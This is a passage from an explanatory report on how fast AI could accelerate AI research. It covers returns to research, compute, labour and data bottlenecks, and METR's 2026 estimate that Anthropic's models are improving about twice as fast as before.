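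An initial jump in research speed can matter more than r. If automation immediately made research ten times as fast, all the times in the worked example would be a tenth as long. Ten doublings at an r of 0.7 would then take 16 months, slightly less than the 19 months they would take at an r of 1.2 without the jump. Evidence that r is below 1 would therefore count against continuing acceleration, but it would not rule out a fast takeoff.

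Davidson and Houlden include the initial jump in their model, along with the diminishing returns to parallel work, the distance to the limits of software, and r. Since all four are uncertain, they run the model many times with different combinations of values. They estimate that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (20 to 53 doublings) before it reached effective limits.

In the worked example, such limits affect how far AI gets much more than how long it takes. At an r of 1.2, 20 doublings take 25 months and 53 take just over 27. At an r of 1, they take 5 and 13 years. At an r of 0.7, even 20 doublings take more than 250 years. But the short times at an r of 1.2 become unrealistic toward the end, because the 53rd doubling would have to happen in about five hours, while a frontier training run can currently take three months or more.

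Other forecasters use milestones in ability instead of doublings of efficiency. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects takeoff to last 1.5 years at full speed. The group measures takeoff from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

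The 1.5-year estimate, at least as Gan models it, depends on growing compute as well as better AI researchers, so citing it as the likely length of a software intelligence explosion would leave out the effect of growing compute. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and by the end of takeoff, better AI makes research ten times as fast for the same compute. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, as in one of Gan's examples, the whole takeoff would last 81 months at the starting pace. Growing compute alone would cut it to 30 months, better AI researchers alone to 32, and both together to 18.

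### Full automation, acceleration and explosion

People often move from "AI will do all AI research" to "AI progress will explode" as if the second statement repeated the first. Cunningham and colleagues separate three ideas that this runs together:

- **Full automation.** AI can make technological improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, without their help and at the same cost. Companies might still employ people, for instance because regulation requires it.
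- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.
- **Explosion.** In the strict mathematical sense, capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration, because r may be below 1. AI could then do every research task and still take longer to make each improvement than the last. Acceleration requires only that better AI increases research output strongly enough, which could happen while people still do some of the work.

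Acceleration may be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half the compute, then even if AI reduces the compute for one to zero, overall efficiency only doubles, and progress stalls until somebody improves the other. Some individual algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

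Growth can keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, the measure would eventually outgrow any exponential curve but still be finite on every date. The standard equation obscures this possibility because any r above 1 leads to infinity in finite time.

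Ord traces the difference to generation time, the time between one AI system and the better system it helps to build. Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, as though every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. Real developers have to design, train and test a system before it can contribute to its successor. Progress can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

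A 1985 example by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff shows how much this matters. Solomonoff supposed that AI researchers would keep doubling the speed of computers, and that each doubling would also double the speed at which the researchers work. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the last, as in Christiano's example, and if the first takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four. Now suppose that each new generation of computers takes at least three months to arrive. The first four doublings still take 45 months, but every later doubling takes three months. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, but the growth rate no longer rises.

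Ord thinks something like this is quite plausible for AI. Progress would speed up as AI took over the research and shortened the generation time, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally level off near some limit. Extrapolating from the accelerating phase would predict far too much progress, and extrapolating from the period when humans did the research would predict too little.

Measurements over a limited period cannot settle which path AI is on. An r above 1 this year is evidence of acceleration, but r could fall as the easy improvements run out, and an r below 1 today could rise as AI learns to do more of the work. Researchers would also need to know how r is changing and how far developers can shorten the generation time. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

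For safety, though, the right threshold may be lower than an explosion in the strict sense. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before. Society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new ability.

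## Could compute, human work or data hold the acceleration back?

An r above 1 guarantees acceleration only if more AI labour is enough to produce more research. Research also uses chips for experiments, data for training and, so far, people. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while one of these inputs stays fixed, the effect on research depends on how well the extra AI researchers can substitute for that input.

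Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one makes up for a lack of the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0 they are like left and right shoes, and extra units of one add nothing. A standard formula for research effort R, with labour W and compute C weighted equally, is

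R = (½ × W^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

If compute stays fixed and only labour grows, research effort rises by these factors:

| σ | Labour grows 10-fold | Labour grows 1,000-fold | Labour grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

Chan and colleagues estimate that a company that now employs thousands of people could have 20 million AI researchers, an increase of more than a thousandfold. Depending on σ, research output could stay the same, double or grow hundreds of times larger. When inputs are complements, output always has a ceiling, but it can be far above the present level.

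### Tasks that only people can do

Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, shares the concern that, under the usual equation, enough mediocre researchers can replace a genius. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore divides AI research into tasks that complement one another. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI can do on its tasks with a given amount of compute.

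If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and AI labour is unlimited, research can grow at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling if σ is 0.61 | Ceiling if σ is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 6 times | 2 times |
| 90% | about 370 times | 10 times |
| 99% | about 130,000 times | 100 times |

When σ is 0, automating half the tasks at most doubles research, because people can then spend twice as much time on each remaining task. When σ is 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, doing a lot of work on the automated tasks partly makes up for doing too little on the others. A company with limited compute would gain less than the ceiling, because its total research effort can't exceed the combined effort of its human and AI researchers.

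In this model, neither kind of progress can produce an explosion alone. If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks left to people eventually hold everything back. If AI only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same compute over more of them. So there are two returns to research, one for efficiency and one for the ceiling that capability sets, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimated them from recent trends and ran 200,000 simulations with different input values:

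| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. His firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

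The efficiency return is a version of r that counts only staff as research effort. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of efficiency growth, and the return depends heavily on which one is used. It would be about 1.4 based only on the fall in the compute needed to run models at a fixed level of performance, and 0.1 based only on the training improvements that help equally at every scale.

The estimate of the capability return is sensitive to the data and assumptions behind it. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. From an estimate of how research work is spread across task lengths, he concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This figure comes from a curve fitted to only 15 METR tasks, those longer than four hours. When he fits the same curve to tasks longer than one hour,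 the capability return is about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has a similar effect, and the two changes together lower the return to about 0.5.

Task length may also be the wrong measure of how much work remains for people. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested handled the engineering and failed at judgement. If AI learns judgement last, people could still do much of their current share of the work even as time horizons grow.

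Nobody has measured σ for AI research tasks. The value of 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation in general. Tadepalli's model also never reaches full automation, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if people had no tasks left.

### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. He leaves out the compute that researchers use to test ideas, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace this experimental compute. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

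Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can substitute one for the other buys so much more compute that wages become a smaller share of its spending. Wages did become a smaller share, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, compute would not prevent a software intelligence explosion.

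They then counted experiments the size of a frontier training run instead of raw compute. Training runs had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they could not replace these experiments with more researchers. The estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

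Data from the same companies and years thus support opposite conclusions. Which is right depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. If they do, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only a fixed number of experiments, and better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training by the same factor. An explosion would then require progress to accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers and no help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

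The evidence for this assumption is mixed. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues drew useful conclusions about large models from much smaller ones, but Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. AI might also get better at extrapolating from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for extrapolation but treat it as constant, so their second estimate would be too pessimistic if AI kept improving extrapolation.

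The statistics are not enough to answer the question. The first version has better data, but adding training compute to the analysis changed the answer, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Calculating compute prices another way also lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu also assume, based on a press report about OpenAI, that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true ratio stayed constant, assuming the wrong one doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's estimates. If it changed over the years, both of their estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong.

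### Algorithms that help only at large scale

A fixed stock of chips also limits the size of training runs, and some algorithms may need large runs to be worth using. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period. Together, the inventions they tested cut compute by a factor of less than ten.

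Their proposed explanation is that the biggest gains grow with scale. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate that switching to the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. Hoffmann and colleagues' better balance between model size and data reduces it by another factor of 3.7. Adding the improvements that help equally at every scale brings the total reduction to a factor of about 3,360. The two changes whose benefits depend on scale account for 88% of this, measured in doublings.

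Such gains can make a company seem to improve its algorithms when it only buys more chips. If it trains ever larger models with the same modern recipe, its algorithmic efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. An r calculated from the LSTM comparison would therefore be too high.

The figure of 3,360 depends on a very long extrapolation, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test better data or anything invented after 2023, including recent reinforcement learning. But their result makes it harder to assume that small experiments are enough. If a new design's advantage appears only at scale, researchers might discard it after a small test.

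Cunningham and colleagues show what an extreme version would mean for an explosion. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms raise capability only until A equals T. After that, even a perfect AI researcher achieves nothing more without extra compute.

They reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing and those were the ones worth finding, rather than because there were no others to find. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

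This is a good reason not to treat the historical pattern as a law, but it isn't evidence that the search would succeed. Hardly anyone with a frontier budget has tried it for long. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly distinguishes the question we want to answer, whether algorithms alone could drive a takeoff with total compute held constant, from the narrower questions that available data can answer.

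### The cost of long reasoning

Reasoning models generate text, called a chain of thought (COT), before they answer. They solve harder problems by generating more of it, which takes more inference compute. *COT Scaling implies slower takeoff speeds*, a 2024 LessWrong post, concludes that takeoff will be slower if AI gains abilities this way. If AI can match a human researcher only by reasoning at enormous length, a company can't run many such AI researchers at once.

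We can test this by raising the number of tokens that Chan and colleagues assume for a day of research, shown in the first row:

| Tokens for one day of research | Equivalent number of researchers |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 20 million |
| 50 million | 200,000 |
| 5 billion | 2,000 |

If a day of research took 10,000 times as many tokens as they assume, AI would add only about as many researchers as a frontier company already employs. So it is true that heavy token use could remove most of the initial jump from automation.

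How long this lasts depends on how quickly the cost falls. Tadepalli cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given score on a science test about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold reduction takes four years. Chan and colleagues cite falls in the price of a given ability of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, which would shorten the time to somewhere between eight months and two years. Better hardware caused part of those falls, so the 3.2-fold rate is more relevant if chips stay fixed. But AIs doing the research could also work on making themselves cheaper to run.

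Long reasoning also makes abilities available earlier, so some of the apparent slowness comes from an earlier start and doesn't delay the end. Raemon's point about smooth takeoffs applies here too, because AI that contributes to research sooner can speed up what follows. The argument supports a smaller initial jump, but it supports a slow takeoff only if research-level reasoning stays expensive to run for years.

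### When the easy gains run out

Even if a company can afford millions of AI researchers, they might run out of useful ideas. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty describe a version of this in their apple-picking model, where possible improvements hang at different heights and an AI can pick those within its reach. It picks them quickly and cheaply, but after that, more copies or more time achieve little until a better AI can reach higher.

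A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe is consistent with this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that many people had already worked on. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human labour, which costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a single task, so it is weak evidence about AI research as a whole, but it suggests that the number of AI researchers is a poor guide to what they can achieve.

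The model doesn't rule out acceleration, because each new AI may be able to find harder improvements than the last. Acceleration depends on whether the improvements one AI can find are enough to build a successor that can find noticeably harder ones. If they are, progress would come in spurts, one for each generation. Measuring returns late in a generation would then make AI research look more exhausted than it is.

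### Does progress depend on data?

Researchers usually use "algorithmic progress" to mean whatever improvement remains after they account for compute. Epoch AI notes that this includes better training data, which makes the term a bit of a misnomer. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for much of this improvement. In Millidge's experience, few algorithmic inventions of recent years had a massive impact. The main exception was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, together with an extra training stage before it, and both depend heavily on their datasets. Most other inventions, such as new optimisers, mattered far less than better data.

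Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, directly compared the contributions of model design and data. For model design, they compared GPT-2 with the much newer OLMo-2. For data, they compared a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with about 9 billion tokens, and a far larger, more carefully filtered collection from 2025. The better data contributed more, though they warn against concluding that the work on models was unimportant.

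Gundlach and colleagues estimate that data contributed at most a factor of three, but they consider this highly uncertain. They measure loss on text, and filtering the data could make a model much better at useful tasks without lowering that loss much.

If Millidge is right, a data shortage could be a serious obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for AI that is better than they are. A linkpost of *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* infers that progress will be slower than people expect once data runs out between 2028 and 2031, unless human-level AI has arrived by then.

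That inference holds only if AI can't make its own data. AI already does so in mathematics and coding, through reinforcement learning. The same approach suits AI research, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering web text to give a one-time gain, but think AI could help design reinforcement learning tasks. Producing better data would then be another kind of research that AI could automate.

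Biology is different because the data may have to come from slow or expensive experiments. A lack of data therefore seems more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it everywhere. AI could improve quickly at the work that produces better AI while improving slowly at work where the data can only come from the physical world.

### What does a bottleneck prove?

A bottleneck will prevent an explosion if the scarce input is a complement to the other inputs, its supply stays fixed and AI can't find ways to need less of it. Each premise needs its own evidence, and the last is usually the weakest.

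We can infer little about takeoff speed from a ceiling, even a real one, until we know how high it is. In Tadepalli's model, automating 90% of the tasks still allows ten times as much research under the harshest assumption, σ = 0. The ceiling can also rise as companies keep buying chips, so a shortage of compute would tie the pace of AI progress to the growth of compute rather than stop it.

Conversely, the absence of a bottleneck so far does not show that none will appear, because labour and compute have grown together. In the formula at the start of this section, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is. The history would therefore look much the same whether labour and compute were complements or substitutes. The difference appears only when one input grows far faster than the other, and automated research would cause this by multiplying labour much faster than anyone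 can build chips.

Companies could look for the difference now by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Using AI agents as the labour would save money. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they expected little from either change alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest a compute bottleneck that AI labour could not easily overcome.

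## Is AI already speeding up AI research, and what would that prove?

AI already does part of the research at leading companies, and several published figures suggest how much it helps. Counts of code are the weakest evidence, because they measure what AI produces rather than what the company learns from it. Staff surveys and the share of research that AI leads are stronger evidence. The rate at which new models improve is the most direct measure of the pace of progress, although it doesn't show why the pace has changed. For Anthropic we have all four kinds of figures, and the first three have risen far more than the pace of progress.

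### Why the indirect figures rise so fast

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed about eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. The company's October securities filing reported that the figure had risen to more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and that even the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

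Coding is also only part of research. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on everything else and finish twice as many projects. Those projects would need twice as much code, and any code beyond that would be wasted.

Kwa (2026), who works at METR, considers less rigid assumptions, under which extra code can partly substitute for other work. If code and other work have equal weight in a standard economic formula, eight times the code yields √8 times the research, or about 2.8 times. All of Kwa's models give an uplift of more than two, where uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. But they assume that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Someone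 replied to Kwa that easier coding lets people test more product ideas, but that they find good ones only about as often as before.

Staff surveys collect self-reported estimates of productivity. According to wunan, a LessWrong user, heavy users of Claude at Anthropic at first reported a median twofold productivity uplift. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gave a figure of about fourfold. By November, staff were informally reporting about twelvefold.

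According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold productivity gain would mean that Anthropic would do equally well without any AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post describes such a gain as very unlikely.

People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as METR's trials with software developers showed. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Surveys may be better at showing the direction of a change than its size. When METR asked technical workers how much AI raised the value of their work, the median answer was 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5-fold. However, the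 workers gave the 2025 figure from memory. Even an accurate answer would be larger than the speed-up in AI progress, because research also depends on experimental compute, which doesn't grow just because staff work faster.

The share of research that AI leads shows how far automation has advanced, but not how much faster research is going. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If Claude took over 26% of the existing work, and people spread their time over the other 74%, the company would get through 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. The gain would be smaller if Claude led the less important projects. The share could also rise without any gain if Claude led many extra projects that nobody would otherwise have thought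 worth doing.

Spending on AI labour has the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds the agents much more valuable than before, but compute is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from an assessment that METR published on November 5, 2026. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR is funded by donations, according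 to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
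| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers together | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. METR suggests two reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent speed-up is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The overall assessment covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show that research judgement is improving twice as fast.

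Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace, could explain the data from public models alone. The unreleased internal models don't fit that explanation, and recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos combined with a pace 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well. The distinction matters for forecasting because a jump may happen only once, whereas a faster pace keeps adding to the gain.

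METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. But METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Outsiders can examine the AECI scores and argue about the trend, as dprkay did, but they have to take METR's judgement about the cause largely on trust.

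In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in it.

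The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's assessment that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees with the company that their catastrophic risk was low.

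### Does faster progress mean that AI caused it?

A company's progress can speed up because it buys more compute, hires more people, trains a larger model or finds a better training method. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change at Anthropic. The other causes are harder to rule out.

Progress can accelerate without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI attributed the earlier acceleration in its measures of AI ability to reasoning models. METR's baseline runs until October 2025, so it already includes the first reasoning models. Their arrival therefore can't explain the later speed-up, but further growth in reinforcement learning might explain some of it.

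The timing is also evidence against AI being the main cause of the speed-up at first. Better research shows up in models only after a company has trained new ones, and dprkay expects this delay to be fairly long. If AI labour caused a speed-up in October 2025, much of that labour must have come from tools available months earlier. METR had found that experienced developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. METR thinks that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, and that AI accounts for most of the acceleration now. These judgements are compatible because AI could be sustaining a speed-up that other factors started.

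Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Suppose better algorithms normally account for half of progress and growth in training compute for the other half. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

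Research on algorithms needs experimental compute as well as labour. If the two are equally important and only labour grows faster, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift in labour has to keep growing to hold progress at its new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed today is about tenfold, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

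Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. This is weak confirmation, because both numbers are very uncertain and staff have a record of overestimating. By the same arithmetic, if algorithms supply half of progress, a fourfold uplift makes total progress only 1.5 times as fast, even before accounting for improvements getting harder to find. A twofold uplift makes it 1.2 times as fast. Someone who thinks staff are only about twice as productive should therefore look for another explanation of most of the acceleration.

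If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR guesses, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the earlier rate. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, less than the headline factor of two.

It is therefore reasonable to infer that AI caused the speed-up at Anthropic in late 2026, but the AECI trend alone is not enough to support that inference. METR also had interviews and internal data. For other companies, a faster rise in benchmark scores would not by itself show the cause. Cunningham and colleagues suggest figures that companies could publish to help identify it, including the share of technical advances that AI produced. They also want randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises productivity.

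### How strong must the feedback be?

Suppose that AI did cause the acceleration. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much better AI would have to make research for the acceleration to sustain itself without more compute or human labour. They wrote the condition as

r × e × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, set at 1, and e is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. The number 6.5 comes from past models and converts growth in algorithmic efficiency into ECI points. Solving for e gives a threshold of 1/6.5, or about 15%.

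Gaining one ECI point through better algorithms requires a roughly 15% increase in efficiency. When r is 1, research effort must also grow by 15% to keep up the pace as improvements get harder to find. If the improved model makes research 15% more productive, it provides that extra effort. If it raises productivity by more than 15%, the next point arrives sooner. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

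Nobody has measured such a gain directly, so the researchers made a rough estimate from a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers any faster. They then took the fourfold uplift in the Mythos Preview system card as the result of those 16 points. If every point multiplied productivity by the same factor x, then

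x^16 = 4, so x = 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

This is a gain of 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%. A gain of 15% per point would have compounded to more than ninefold over the 16 points.

The researchers think that the fourfold figure is probably too high, and that the effect on research effort as a whole is smaller than the effect on human tasks. The size of the second correction depends on how much labour matters. The right-hand column assumes that labour and compute have equal weight, as in Cotra's calculation:

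| Uplift to labour over 16 points | Gain per point if only labour mattered | Gain per point if labour has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4% | 2% |
| 4-fold | 9% | 4% |
| 12-fold | 17% | 8% |

Even the twelvefold uplift that staff now report would be too small in the right-hand column. That figure is also for newer models, which are more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would be lower than the table shows.

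However, the threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If r were 2.1, as the 2026 estimate of efficiency growth implies, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. But OpenAI's much greater use of coding agents suggests that research effort may have grown faster recently than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would raise the threshold again.

The 9% is also an average over the period since early 2025. The gain per point has probably been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The current gain could therefore be close to the threshold even though the average is low. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough, but they don't rule out that it soon will be. They finished their paper seven weeks before METR published its assessment.

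### Shorter timelines and an intelligence explosion

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions people might draw from METR's finding. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The other is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, even if compute stays fixed.

He considers the finding strong evidence for the first, because AI is already much closer to fully automating research than he had realised and is improving faster. Other forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection extends far beyond a short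 series of data, and the last projects to be automated may be the hardest.

Davidson thinks the case for an intelligence explosion has become only moderately stronger. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

His view has changed most about how much research labour a gain in capability produces. A moderate rise on the capability index seems to have brought a large increase in quality-adjusted research labour. This conclusion depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration, and the evidence for that isn't public.

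Davidson's view of the step from labour to total effort has changed less. Some economists hold that if labour grows faster and compute does not, compute will hold progress back almost completely. Anthropic's labour has grown faster without a matching acceleration in compute, and progress still roughly doubled, so Davidson considers this strong version of the bottleneck argument refuted. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he always thought more plausible. Progress may also depend on algorithms that work only at larger scales. METR foresees no bottleneck over the next year, which is some evidence against both possibilities, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement.

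The doubling doesn't show whether compute will become a bottleneck. If labour has risen tenfold, as Cotra estimates, research effort has risen 2.7-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.8 and 3.2-fold at an elasticity of 1. Both results are close to the increase that Cotra's reasoning requires, and the data are too uncertain to distinguish them, but only an elasticity of 0.8 implies a ceiling.

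Davidson now thinks his third step, from research effort to capability, is slightly stronger. Some recent progress came from reinforcement learning, which made improvements easier to find, so each unit of effort produced more than he had expected. People who doubt that AI labour caused the acceleration METR found should raise their confidence in this step by more. If the acceleration isn't a measurement error and AI labour doesn't explain it, research must have yielded more for the same effort.

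Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's main estimate doesn't show whether it compounds, because it compares only one faster rate with one slower rate. A company whose progress doubled in speed and then stayed at that speed would produce the same result. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising, for instance to three and then five times the old rate. But growth in compute and staff could explain some or all of such a rise, and both were growing at Anthropic during the period METR studied. Researchers would have to estimate how much of the rise would remain without that growth.

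So a speed-up caused by AI is not necessarily self-sustaining, and Davidson thinks either outcome is still possible. He also thinks that full automation would make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further, and that society could not handle even this.

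## Does a fast rise in capability mean a fast change in the economy?

AI capability can grow much faster than economic output. Even if AI research at Anthropic is progressing at twice its former pace, a hospital or a building site gains nothing from this until it puts better AI to useful work.

### Better algorithms without more output

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which AI uses to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which it uses to produce goods and services. A software intelligence explosion requires only the narrow kind. AI that writes better training code helps build its successor even if it can't run a warehouse.

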